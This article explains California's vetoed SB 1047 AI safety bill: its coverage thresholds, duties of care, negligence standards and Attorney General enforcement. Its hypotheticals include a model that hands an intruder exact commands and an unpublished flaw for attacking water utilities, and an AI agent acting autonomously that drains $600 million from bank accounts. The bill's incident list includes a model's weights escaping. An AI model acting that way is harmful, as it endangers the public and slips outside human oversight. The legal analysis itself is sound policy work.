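# The liability provisions of California's SB 1047 and the fight over them

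## What SB 1047 proposed and the law it built on

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill about the most expensive AI models. It would have required the companies that train such models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and allowed the state's Attorney General to sue companies that did not. Both houses of the Legislature passed it at the end of August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, so it never became law and no court has interpreted it.

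Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, authored the bill. Its sponsors, which in Sacramento are outside groups that promote a bill, were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a San Francisco research nonprofit; Encode Justice, a youth-led group; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy and corporate power. In the last group's *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024), its director, Teri Olle, presented the bill as a break with decades in which large technology companies had put profits ahead of the public.

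The bill was written for models that nobody was known to have built yet. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on June 18, is the fullest official statement of the bill's purpose from that summer. It opens with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies, who warned that their employers had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. The committee's staff called the bill's requirements "not onerous" and argued that its risk assessments broadly matched what developers already claimed to do. If that was right, much of the bill would have turned voluntary promises into legal duties. The analysis is sympathetic to the bill, though, and trade associations including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress already opposed the bill.

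### Passage through the Legislature

Wiener introduced the bill on February 7, 2024. Legislators amended it ten times, five in the Senate (March 20, April 8, April 16, April 30 and May 16) and five in the Assembly (June 5, June 20, July 3, August 19 and August 22). The votes below come from the official bill history, which the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy reproduces in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

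| Date in 2024 | Step | Ayes–noes |
|---|---|---|
| February 7 | Introduction in the Senate | |
| April 2 | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9–0 |
| April 23 | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11–0 |
| May 16 | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5–0 |
| May 21 | Senate floor | 32–1 |
| June 18 | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8–0 |
| July 2 | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9–1 |
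| August 15 | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11–3 |
| August 28 | Assembly floor | 48–16 |
| August 29 | Senate agreement to the Assembly's amendments | 30–9 |
| September 9 | Presentation to the governor | |
| September 29 | Veto | |

Other sources give different counts for the last two votes. For the Assembly vote, the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) gives 41–9, and the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's press release *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* gives 49–15. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) settles the matter by listing the names of 48 members in favour and 16 against. For the Senate's final vote, the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* gives 29–9, one aye fewer than the official history. Nobody seems to have explained the differences, which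 don't affect the outcome but do appear in later writing about the bill.

Senate votes against the bill rose from one in May to nine in August. Overriding a veto in California takes two thirds of each house, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The bill's final Senate majority met that threshold, but its Assembly majority was six votes short. The bill's official history ends with the veto awaiting consideration in the Senate.

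Because of the ten amendments, a criticism from May or June may concern text that was gone by August. In June, for instance, the bill still created a state office called the Frontier Model Division and required developers to publish uniform price schedules for access to their models. Amendments removed both provisions and changed the standard of care from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". The definitions and duties below follow the enrolled text sent to Newsom, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), except where an earlier version helps to explain it.

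### Which models the bill covered

The duties applied to the developer of a "covered model". A newly trained model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication) and that computing cost more than $100 million.

The bill based the cost on the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, as reasonably assessed by the developer, so a company that owned its own chips could not avoid coverage by citing a lower internal cost. Salaries and data purchases did not count.

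The price of computing determined which of the two tests set the threshold for coverage. At $1 per 10^18 operations, a developer would reach $100 million and 10^26 operations together. At a higher price, the developer would reach $100 million first, so coverage would depend on the operations test. The dollar test would decide coverage if the price were lower. At 50 cents per 10^18 operations, for example, a developer could run 2×10^26 operations, twice the nominal limit, before reaching $100 million. As long as computing kept getting cheaper, the dollar test would therefore have let ever larger training runs go uncovered.

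From January 1, 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have set the number of operations by regulation, and the original number would have applied until it did. The agency could not have changed the $100 million figure, which would have risen only with inflation each year from 2026 unless the Legislature amended the statute. The June committee analysis cited this limit as reassurance for smaller companies.

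A developer could also create a covered model by fine-tuning, which means adjusting an existing model's parameters by training it on additional data. The existing model had to be a covered model, and the fine-tuning had to use at least 3×10^25 operations and more than $10 million worth of computing. The dollar condition was a late addition; the June version had only the number of operations. Under the final text, a startup that spent $2 million fine-tuning a covered model would not have become a developer of a covered model, regardless of what capabilities it added. The bill classed copies and lesser modifications as "covered model derivatives", for which the original developer kept some responsibility.

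These tests measured how much computing went into a model rather than what the model could do, on the assumption that dangerous abilities would appear first in the largest models. Newsom attacked that assumption in his veto message.

### What counted as critical harm

The bill used the term "critical harm" for the catastrophes that developers had to guard against, and it defined four categories. In each category, a covered model or a derivative of one had to have caused the harm or "materially enabled" it, meaning that the model made a real contribution to harm that somebody else brought about.

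The first was the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that causes mass casualties. Financial damage could not substitute for casualties, so a radiological device that forced the costly evacuation of a city but hurt few people would not have qualified.

The second category of harm covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that led to mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The bill defined critical infrastructure as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in the state. An attack counted only if the model carried it out itself or provided "precise instructions" for it, so general advice about computer security would not have been enough.

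The third limb covered a model acting largely on its own. It again required mass casualties or $500 million of damage. The model also had to be acting with limited human oversight, and its conduct had to result in death, great bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property. Finally, the same conduct by a human had to be a crime under California's Penal Code that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or soliciting or assisting such a crime. The bill made the comparison with a human because criminal law depends on states of mind, and it is far from clear that software has any. An AI agent that emptied bank accounts of $600 million with nobody supervising it would meet these conditions. The June version of this limb covered only conduct equivalent to a "serious or violent felony". The final version covered a longer list of crimes but added the requirement of a concrete injury or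 loss.

The last category was a catch-all for "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity to the rest. A court would have had to decide which harms were comparable with little guidance, since the enrolled text doesn't define mass casualties either.

Three exclusions narrowed the definition. It did not cover harm from information in a model's output that an ordinary person could reasonably find in public sources other than a covered model or its derivatives. It did not cover harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to that software's ability to do the harm. It also did not cover harm that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model did not cause or materially enable.

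In a hypothetical case, an intruder asks a covered model how to break into the control systems of several California water utilities. The model gives exact commands for those systems and identifies an unpublished flaw in them, and the resulting attack does $700 million of damage. This is a critical harm under the definition because water systems are critical infrastructure, the instructions are precise, the damage is above $500 million, and no ordinary person could have looked up the flaw.

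In the second example, a poisoner asks the same model about a toxic gas. The model repeats a recipe that appears in standard chemistry books and on public websites, and the poisoner uses the gas to kill many people. The gas is a chemical weapon and caused mass casualties, so the case meets the first limb. It still falls under the exclusion for public information, because the recipe was available without the model.

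The difficult cases lie between these two. Suppose each step of the recipe is public, but the steps are scattered across forty technical papers, and only an expert would know which to pick and how to combine them. The exclusion depended on what an "ordinary person" could "reasonably" access, and that wording supports the view that the model's assembled answer is not public information. A developer could reply that every fact in the answer was public. The enrolled text does not resolve this question, which could have mattered a good deal because collecting and explaining scattered material is much of what language models are useful for.

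### What a developer had to do

Section 22603 of the enrolled text contained the developer's duties. In the order of the section, and with some of the smaller ones combined, a developer had to do the following before it began to train a covered model:

1. Put in place reasonable cybersecurity protections against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification of the model, including by attackers with great expertise and large resources.
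2. Build the capability to carry out a prompt "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under the developer's control. The developer also had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.
3. Write and implement a safety and security protocol, the plan for managing catastrophic risk.
4. Make senior staff responsible for following the protocol as written, and review it every year.
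5. Publish the protocol with redactions, send that version to the Attorney General, and hand over the full version on request.
6. Take reasonable care to implement any other appropriate measures to keep the model from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Further duties applied before the developer released the model, or used it for anything beyond training, evaluation and compliance with the law:

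7. Assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and keep records of the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.
8. Take reasonable care to put safeguards in place, and to make sure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace the model's actions and any resulting critical harm back to it.
9. Refrain from using or releasing the model in those ways at all if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

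The remaining duties continued for as long as the model was in use:

10. Re-evaluate the protections and procedures every year and, from January 1, 2026, hire an independent auditor every year to check compliance with the section.
11. Send the Attorney General an annual statement of compliance, with the first one due within 30 days of the model's first release or use beyond testing.
12. Report any AI safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning enough to form a reasonable belief that it had happened.

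The protocol was central to this scheme. It had to set out protections that would satisfy the developer's duty of care if the developer carried them out successfully. It had to identify a testing procedure and explain how the tests accounted for later changes to the model, such as somebody removing its safeguards, and for the chance that people might use the model to create another dangerous one. It also had to describe when the developer would shut the model down. The requirements had to be objective and specific enough for an outsider to tell readily whether the developer had followed them, so a general commitment to safety would not have been enough.

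The ban in item 9 covered some internal uses of a model as well as its release. A company that kept a model in house and used it to write its own software or run its own operations would have been using it for a purpose beyond training and evaluation. It would have had to finish its assessment first, just as if it were about to sell access to the public. The ban did not require proof that the model was harmless. It prohibited only unreasonable risk, and the bill set no numerical threshold for when a risk became unreasonable.

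The audit requirement had grown stronger since June, when the bill called for a certificate from a state-accredited auditor starting in 2028. The final text required outside audits starting in 2026. The auditor had to list any breaches it found and assess the developer's internal controls, and the developer had to publish a redacted copy of the report. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign the annual statement of compliance. That officer had to assess the critical harms the model might reasonably cause and the risk that following the protocol would not be enough to prevent them.

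The bill counted four kinds of event as incidents if they demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm: a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request; the theft, leak, malicious use or escape of its parameters; a critical failure of the controls around it; and its unauthorised use to cause or enable a critical harm. The theft of a model could therefore be reportable before anyone had misused the stolen copy.

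Some of these duties were easy to check, such as publishing the protocol and filing the 72-hour report. Others depended on judgement, above all the repeated instruction to take reasonable care, and most of the argument over liability was about these. Section 22603 offered some help by requiring developers to consider industry best practice and guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for technical standards. But developers did not have to follow that guidance, and there was no official standard for catastrophic AI risk that they could adopt to be sure of complying.

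Beyond the developer's duties, the bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model. It would also have protected employees who reported dangers to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's regulations and guidance, and a consortium would have planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

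### Negligence and the ways to enforce it

"Reasonable care" comes from the law of negligence, which covers injuries caused by carelessness rather than on purpose. California has long had a general rule of this kind, which the Senate Judiciary Committee listed as existing law in its analysis of SB 1047. Under Section 1714(a) of the Civil Code, people are responsible for injuries they cause to others by a "want of ordinary care or skill" in managing their property or person. The rule makes an allowance where the injured person was also to blame.

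A person who sues for negligence must prove four things. For example, a contractor might dig a trench across a footpath and leave it uncovered overnight, and a walker might fall in and break a leg.

The contractor must have owed the walker a *duty* of care, which he did, since anyone who digs up a path can foresee that people will walk along it. There must also be a *breach*, meaning that he did less than a reasonable person would have done in the same situation, which was to cover the trench or put up a barrier. He can be in breach even if he meant well and did his best. *Causation* requires that the fall would not have happened without the breach, and that it was the kind of result one could expect from an open trench. Finally, there must be *damage*, which here is the broken leg and what it cost. If nobody falls in, nobody has a claim, even though the contractor was just as careless.

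Each element of negligence is harder to establish with an AI model. The people a model harms may be strangers to the developer, so the developer may dispute that it owed them a duty. What a reasonable developer would do is uncertain while the technology is new and companies' practices differ. In the water utility case, the developer will argue that the criminal caused the damage. The requirement of damage raises a different problem for a law about catastrophes, because a negligence claim arises only after the event. The prospect of a claim larger than everything a company owns also deters the company less than the size of the claim would suggest, because nobody can collect more than the company has.

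Legal systems can enforce a duty of care in several ways, which people on both sides of the SB 1047 debate sometimes confused. In a private lawsuit, the injured person sues and must prove the four elements to receive compensation. In a civil action by the state, a public official such as the Attorney General sues over the breach of a statute. The statute determines what the official has to prove, which may or may not include an injury. In the case of a regulator's fine, an agency investigates, decides for itself that a company has broken the rules and orders it to pay, and a court becomes involved only if the company appeals.

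Section 22606 of SB 1047 let the Attorney General bring civil suits to enforce the bill, but the Attorney General would have had to persuade a court. Neither the Government Operations Agency nor the Board of Frontier Models could fine a developer. The bill gave victims no new right to sue over a breach of its duties, though a separate provision let employees who suffered retaliation ask a court for an order. Section 22608 stated that the bill's duties added to other legal duties and did not limit anyone's existing rights or remedies, so a victim who already had a negligence claim would have kept it.

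The Attorney General could have asked for all of the remedies in the table if a court found against a defendant.

| Remedy | Purpose | Who receives the money | Whether it needs a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty | To punish and deter the breach of a statute | The state | Only if the statute requires one |
| Compensatory damages | To make good a loss | Normally the person who suffered it | Yes |
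| Punitive damages | To punish aggravated wrongdoing | Normally the person who sued | Yes, together with conduct far worse than carelessness |
| Injunction | To make someone act, or stop acting | Nobody | No, a threatened harm can be enough |

Courts calculate penalties and damages differently. Damages are based on the victim's loss, so a $700 million loss can lead to a $700 million award. A penalty is based on a formula chosen by the legislature. SB 1047 tied the penalty for developers to the cost of the computing used to train the model, and directed the money to a state fund for law enforcement. If a model was cheap to train by the standards of covered models, its developer could therefore face a modest penalty even if the model caused enormous harm, while damages for the same event were not limited by the training cost.

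After the attack on the water utilities, the utilities could have sued the developer in negligence for their losses, with or without SB 1047. Under the bill, the Attorney General could have brought a separate case seeking a civil penalty from the developer for failing to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The Attorney General could also have asked the judge for an injunction to keep the model off the market until the developer had fixed the safeguards.

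If the developer had released the same model with the same safeguards missing, but no intruder had yet attacked, the utilities could not have sued for negligence damages because they would have lost nothing. Only the Attorney General could have brought a case at that stage.

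## The duty of care: from reasonable assurance to reasonable care

What the Attorney General would have had to prove in such a case depended on the standard for developers, which legislators rewrote during 2024. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions of the bill, three of which show the main changes. The April 16 version required a developer's tests to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model was dangerous. The July 3 version required the tests and the safety and security protocol to provide "reasonable assurance", and the enrolled version required "reasonable care".

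### Three versions of the standard

The California Legislature's April text centered on "hazardous capabilities". A model had one if somebody could use it to cause one of the listed catastrophes, and if doing so would be significantly harder without a covered model. A developer could claim a "limited duty exemption" from most of the safety duties only if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one, after allowing for a margin of safety and for later changes to the model by other people. A developer that could not claim the exemption had to write a protocol specifying tests and test results that would exclude the same possibility.

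This standard was demanding, even with the word "reasonably" in it, because testers who fail to get dangerous help from a model may just have tested it badly. The April text also counted abilities that appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring them out, so a developer had to consider what others could make the model do.

The bill already contained the words "reasonable assurance" in April, but they applied to the protocol as a whole. The protocol had to provide reasonable assurance either that the developer would not produce a model with a hazardous capability or that its safeguards would be enough to prevent critical harm. The developer of a dangerous model could therefore satisfy this part of the bill with adequate safeguards.

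By July 3, legislators had removed the exemption and extended reasonable assurance to the tests. Under the California Legislature's July text, the tests now had to show that the model did not pose an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, which left room for risks small enough to accept. The text defined reasonable assurance only by saying that it "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty", and didn't specify how far below certainty a developer could stop. Financial auditors use "reasonable assurance" to mean a high but not absolute level of confidence, and a court might have adopted that meaning.

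Wiener's August amendments replaced the bill's "reasonable assurance" standard with "reasonable care." Under the enrolled text, the protocol had to identify a testing procedure that took reasonable care to evaluate whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk. The protocol no longer had to specify which test results would be sufficient.

Reasonable care is a standard for conduct, and a person can meet it without having the evidence that assurance requires. A doctor who orders every appropriate scan of a lump has taken reasonable care, even if the scans leave both doctor and patient without any assurance that the lump is harmless.

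### A case with inconclusive tests

Suppose a developer has trained a covered model and wants to know whether it could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. The developer hires the best specialists available, who recruit sixty volunteers without laboratory training and ask each to plan the work, half with the model and half with ordinary internet searches. The group with the model does slightly better, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. The specialists report that cleverer prompting might have gotten more useful answers from the model, and that nobody has a better test.

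Under the April text, the developer could not claim the exemption, because the tests had not ruled out a hazardous capability. It could still release the model, but only if it met the full set of duties and its safeguards kept the remaining risk reasonable.

Under the July text, the developer would have needed test results that gave reasonable assurance. An inconclusive result gives little confidence, so the developer would have fallen short unless its safeguards provided the missing assurance. The lack of a better test would not have been an excuse. On a strict reading, a developer that knew of no test capable of settling the question would have fallen short even earlier, because it could not have written a valid protocol, which was due before training began.

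Under the enrolled text, the same testing would probably have been enough, because a careful company would have done the same. But the developer would also have had to take reasonable care over safeguards, and a careful company takes more precautions after inconclusive tests than after a clean result. It might block detailed answers about virology, or release the model to vetted users first. A court would have asked whether the developer responded sensibly to its own uncertainty.

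The change also shifted the disadvantage of that uncertainty from the developer to the Attorney General. A plaintiff in a civil case normally has to prove the breach. Under the July version, the Attorney General could have pointed to the gap in the developer's evidence. Under the final standard, the Attorney General would have had to identify something that a reasonable developer would have done differently, which is harder when nobody knows what would have worked.

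### The ban on unreasonable risk

Section 22603(c) banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, however much care the developer had taken. A developer could have run every test and installed every safeguard that a reasonable company would, and still have broken the law by releasing a model that posed such a risk.

In the enrolled text, the ban applied if there was an unreasonable risk that the model "will cause or materially enable" a critical harm. In July the wording was "can cause or enable". The change from "can" to "will" turned a test mainly of the model's abilities into one that also depended on who had access to it, how likely they were to try to cause harm, and whether the safeguards would stop them. A developer that released a capable model behind strong protections therefore got more credit under the final wording.

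The better reading of "unreasonable risk" is that it included risks too large to take even after every sensible precaution, so the ban added to the duty of care. A developer could argue that a risk is unreasonable only when someone has neglected a sensible precaution, which would make the ban merely repeat that duty. But section 22603(a)(8) required reasonable care to prevent "unreasonable risks", and this would be circular if only a lack of care could make a risk unreasonable. In the virus case, the Attorney General could have accepted that the testing was exemplary and still argued that the developer should not have released the model.

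The bill did not address dangers that nobody had foreseen. If a model had an ability that no test could have revealed, a court would have had to decide whether the risk was unreasonable given the actual facts, or only given what the developer could have known. The latter seems more likely, because people usually judge whether a risk was reasonable by the information available at the time.

The April text had a more definite rule about foresight, but it applied only when a developer relied on the exemption. A risk counted as reasonably foreseeable if, by the time of release, it had been identified by another developer of a comparable model, the US AI Safety Institute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the proposed state regulator or a testing body that they cited. This would have given courts something concrete to check, but it could also have been harsh, since the other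 developer did not need to have published its finding. The rule was gone by July.

### How a court would judge care

Section 22606(b) of the California Legislature's enrolled text listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

1. The quality of its safety and security protocol.
2. How faithfully it had implemented and followed the protocol.
3. How the protocol compared, both as written and as carried out, with the protocols of rivals whose models were about as powerful.
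4. The quality and rigour of its work in investigating, documenting, evaluating and managing the risks of critical harm.

All four were "relevant but not conclusive", so a protocol's quality would have helped or hurt the developer's case without deciding it.

The list grew out of a provision on jury instructions, a judge's explanations of the law to jurors. The April and July texts required the proposed Frontier Model Division to draft instructions for cases under the bill and send them to the Judicial Council, the policymaking body of California's courts, which could have declined to adopt them. Under the July text, the instructions had to cover the quality of the developer's protocol, how to compare it with those of similar developers, and the rigour of the developer's investigation of risk. When legislators removed the Division from the bill in August, they put these points directly into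 the bill's text, where a court could not have ignored them.

The final factors omit two parts of the April list. One was that a developer's investigation be judged by what was possible given the state of the art, and the other was whether following the protocol might have avoided the particular harm. A court could still have considered both under the general idea of reasonableness.

The AI developer Anthropic (2024) had asked for something similar in a July 23 letter to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The letter proposed replacing most enforcement before harm with liability afterwards. Under this proposal, the quality of a company's protocol would count in deciding whether the company had exercised "reasonable care". Anthropic described the protocols as public records of what companies believed was a reasonable standard of care. It wanted this to apply only after a catastrophe,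 whereas the final factors applied whenever a court judged care under Section 22603.

The factors would have given developers mixed incentives. An ambitious protocol would have helped a developer on quality and in comparison with rivals, but each added promise was one the developer might break, and failure to follow the protocol would have counted against it. A cautious lawyer might have advised a client to promise a little less than it intended to deliver. The quality factor limited this strategy, because a protocol with very few promises would itself have been evidence of carelessness.

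### When the whole industry is careless

The comparison with rival developers is a problem because only a handful of companies could afford to train covered models. If none of them tested for a certain danger, each could say its protocol was comparable to the others'.

Defendants in negligence cases have not traditionally been excused because their whole industry was careless. The best-known American case is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1932. Two tugs had lost their coal barges in a storm off the Atlantic coast. Neither tug had a working radio to receive the weather warnings, and most tug owners at the time did not supply one. Judge Learned Hand still found the owners at fault. He wrote that common practice was often a good guide to reasonable care, but that an entire trade could be too slow to adopt a useful device, and that courts must ultimately decide what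 care was required. California's standard jury instructions similarly allow jurors to consider custom but require them to decide whether the custom itself is reasonable.

SB 1047 was consistent with this rule. The comparison with rivals was not conclusive, and the factors on the quality of the protocol and the rigour of the investigation did not mention them. The Attorney General could have argued that the whole industry's protocols were poor, and called outside scientists to explain what a competent test would have involved.

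That argument would have been harder to make about AI developers than about the tugs. Radios were cheap, already on sale and clearly effective. With AI, a court might find that nobody had tried the missing safeguard, so there was no proof it would have prevented the harm. If poor work was common across the industry, that could have protected developers quite well in practice, even though the law did not treat it as a defence.

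Comparing companies' protocols would have been more useful where they differed. On August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that some companies had still not adopted a protocol and that others had been vague about theirs. Once the bill had made the protocols public, a company whose rivals all ran a certain test would have struggled to explain why it skipped that test.

### Weighing precautions against risk

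Courts need some way to decide which precautions a reasonable person would take. Hand offered a formula in another case about a barge, *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A person is careless if the burden of a precaution (B) is smaller than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

B < P × L

Judges and juries rarely do the calculation, but it captures the weighing of costs and benefits in negligence law. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, stressed in *Guide to SB 1047* that reasonable care balances costs against benefits and doesn't demand every possible precaution.

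The attack on the water utilities did $700 million of damage. Suppose that before release the chance of such an attack was 1%, and that the developer could have cut it to 0.4% by spending $3 million on more testing and repairs. This would have reduced the expected damage by 0.006 × $700 million, or $4.2 million. That is more than the $3 million cost, so a developer that skipped the work was careless. Suppose a second round of testing would also have cost $3 million but lowered the chance only from 0.4% to 0.2%. It would have reduced the expected damage by $1.4 million, so a reasonable developer could have stopped after the first round.

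The calculation depends on numbers that nobody has for AI catastrophes. Shipowners in the 1940s knew roughly how often barges broke loose, but no covered model had ever caused a critical harm, so there was no record to estimate the odds from. One expert might put the chance of the attack at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 100,000. If the first round of testing removes 60% of the risk in either case, that testing is worth $4.2 million to the first expert and $4,200 to the second.

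A court doesn't need an exact figure. The $3 million was worth spending if it reduced the risk by more than about 0.43 percentage points, so a jury would only have to decide whether the evidence favoured a reduction above or below that threshold. This helps when the estimates cluster on one side of the threshold, but not when they range from far below it to well above it.

Very large losses make the formula harder to use. If a pandemic would kill 10,000 people and a court valued each life at $10 million, the loss would be $100 billion. A $3 million precaution would then be worth taking if it lowered the chance of the pandemic by just 3 in 100,000. At that scale, almost any precaution plausibly connected to the danger is worth taking under the formula, and the result depends on a probability too small to measure.

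The burden is also open to argument. If the extra testing delayed the release by two months and lost the developer $50 million in sales, the developer would say that the testing cost $53 million in total. To be worthwhile, the testing would then have to reduce the risk of a $700 million attack by more than 7.5 percentage points. The burden is even larger under the ban in Section 22603(c), because the precaution there is withholding the model. If a release was worth $2 billion and carried a 1% chance of a $700 million attack, the expected loss would be only $7 million. A jury might well still refuse to call that risk reasonable, especially if strangers bore the loss and the developer kept the profit. The bill did not say whether the value of a model could justify the danger it posed to others.

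A later analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection relayed a warning about the same difficulty: precautions based on limited evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared if capabilities jump suddenly. Negligence law leaves this dilemma to the developer first and then to a court, which will know whether the catastrophe happened.

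### Disagreement over the new wording

The sponsors presented reasonable care as a clarification. Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that models can behave in unexpected ways and that developers cannot foresee every harm. He wrote that reasonable care was the most common standard in existing liability law. He also described a related amendment that let developers record their specific tests before release instead of specifying them before training, because testing can involve trial and revision. Both changes moved the bill away from setting in advance what the evidence had to show.

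Calling the change a "clarification" understates it. A developer could satisfy the duty of care on evidence that would not have given reasonable assurance, as the virus case shows. Mowshowitz supported the final bill but called the new standard more relaxed. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a Brookings commentary, similarly predicted less rigour in safety but more legal certainty, because courts had centuries of precedent on reasonable care and far less on reasonable assurance. The point about certainty is only partly convincing. Lawyers know what questions the standard raises, but precedents on matters such as tugs and footpaths do not settle how many biologists a developer should hire.

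Brookings also suspected that a misunderstanding had contributed to the change. Opponents had claimed that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no use of a model could be catastrophic, and researchers at Caltech called the required confidence "virtually impossible". The text at the time already ruled out any need for certainty. The criticism was wrong about that version, though it was more accurate about the April text, which did call for developers to exclude a possibility. No direct evidence shows how much the misunderstanding influenced Wiener.

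The Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, thought the August amendments had gutted the bill. In *California SB 1047*, its founders, Eleveld and Jaisimha (2024), wrote that the technology lobby had turned a watchdog into a lapdog. They mainly objected that the amended bill dropped the Frontier Model Division and no longer allowed lawsuits over negligent practices before any harm occurred. They did not mention the change from reasonable assurance to reasonable care, so their article is weak evidence that the new wording weakened the bill.

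They also complained that "requirements became suggestions". This fairly describes the change to outside guidance, but most of that change came before August. The April text required developers without an exemption to implement official guidance and industry best practices. By July, they only had to "consider" applicable guidance.

Industry critics had the opposite worry, that developers could not know what the law required. Most of their complaints predate the August amendments. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer told lawmakers that the bill would "rely on standards that do not exist". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) called the bill "troublingly vague" in an August 2 letter to Wiener and argued that, without standard measures of AI safety, developers and their auditors would struggle to tell whether a company complied.

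Anthropic gave some support to the factual part of this objection in its July letter. It wrote that best practices in AI safety were still the subject of original research, and that it had found many ambiguities in its own safety policy when it first applied the policy to a product launch, even though its leaders had spent months working on it.

The objection is stronger against reasonable assurance than against reasonable care. If no test can provide assurance, a developer required to provide it cannot comply. But a developer can always act carefully with the knowledge it has, and negligence law has applied to new technologies before anyone had written standards for them. The main alternatives also had drawbacks for developers. Mowshowitz pointed out that these alternatives were strict liability, where a developer pays for the harm however careful it was, or a government list of required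 tests. A list would have been clearer, but Anthropic's July letter warned that officials might be wrong about which measures worked.

Vagueness would have caused the most trouble in the annual audits. A jury decides only once whether care was reasonable, after hearing both sides and usually after a specific accident. The audits would also have covered the duties of care, even in years when nothing had gone wrong. Checking whether a developer had followed its protocol would have been straightforward, but the auditor would also have had to judge whether the protocol was good enough, with no accident to examine and no settled practice to consult.

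Anthropic raised this in its August letter, although by then it believed that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It expected the arrangement to work if the state implemented it well, because the Government Operations Agency could gradually define the standard through regulations for auditors. If the state implemented it badly, the audits might lose their focus on the central safety questions. The agency would have defined much of what reasonable care meant in practice years before a court could.

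## Attorney General suits and enforcement before harm

Under the enrolled text, a court could have ruled on reasonable care only if the Attorney General, the elected head of California's Department of Justice, sued. The Attorney General could sue without a victim's complaint, and could also decide not to sue. Until the April 16 amendments changed "shall" to "may", the bill required the Attorney General to sue on "reasonable cause to believe" that somebody was violating it.

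The California Legislature's July text also let the Labor Commissioner, who enforces the state's wage and workplace laws, sue a developer that silenced or punished a whistleblower if the same conduct violated the Labor Code. The enrolled text left these suits to the Attorney General, although the Labor Commissioner could still publish an employee's complaint if that served the public interest.

Employees could ask a court for an order against a breach of the whistleblower rules, but none of these versions otherwise expressly let an injured person sue over a breach of the bill. California courts infer such a right only where the Legislature clearly intended one, and the bill's list of plaintiffs names only public officials, which suggests that it did not. Until April 16, the bill called for draft jury instructions for "actions brought by individuals injured by a hazardous capability". Those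 suits would presumably have been for negligence, and the wording gave victims no new claim. The April amendments changed the wording to refer to violations of the developers' duties.

To act before any harm occurred, the Attorney General would have had to learn of a breach inside a private company. The published protocols, compliance statements, audit reports and incident reports would have helped, as would reports from employees. The bill would have protected an employee who reported an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the employer was breaking no law and even if the model was too small to be covered.

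### The reversal in August

The remedies available before anyone suffered harm changed a great deal between the spring and the final text.

| Remedy | April 16 text | July 3 text | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil penalties against developers | No harm required | No harm required | Only for a violation that caused death, bodily harm, harm to property or theft, or that was an imminent risk or threat to public safety |
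| Injunctions | Only in response to harm, or to an imminent risk or threat to public safety | Only for a model that had caused death, bodily harm, harm to property or theft, or that was an imminent risk or threat to public safety | No stated condition |
| Shutdown or deletion orders | Deletion on the same condition as injunctions; shutdown with no stated condition | Both on the same condition as injunctions | Not mentioned, but possible under the court's general power to grant injunctions and other relief |
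| Damages | For "persons aggrieved", with no stated condition | No stated condition | No stated condition |

Damages matter least for enforcement before harm, because compensation requires a loss. The Senate Judiciary Committee described a stricter rule when it analysed the March version of the bill. It applied the harm condition to damages, shutdown orders and injunctions, but not to civil penalties, which it listed separately. The April 16 wording, however, attached the condition only to the paragraph on injunctions and deletion.

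Until August, the bill would have let the state seek a penalty from a developer that had hurt nobody, but not an injunction without harm or imminent risk. The enrolled text restricted penalties and removed the restriction on injunctions.

Suppose an employee tells the Attorney General in March 2026 that a developer has released a covered model without safeguards against attacks on water utilities. Nobody has misused the model yet. Under the July text, the Attorney General could have sought a civil penalty at once, but could have obtained an order to add the safeguards only if the judge agreed that the model posed an imminent risk. The developer might have paid the penalty and kept the model on the market, though it would have risked a higher penalty for a further violation.

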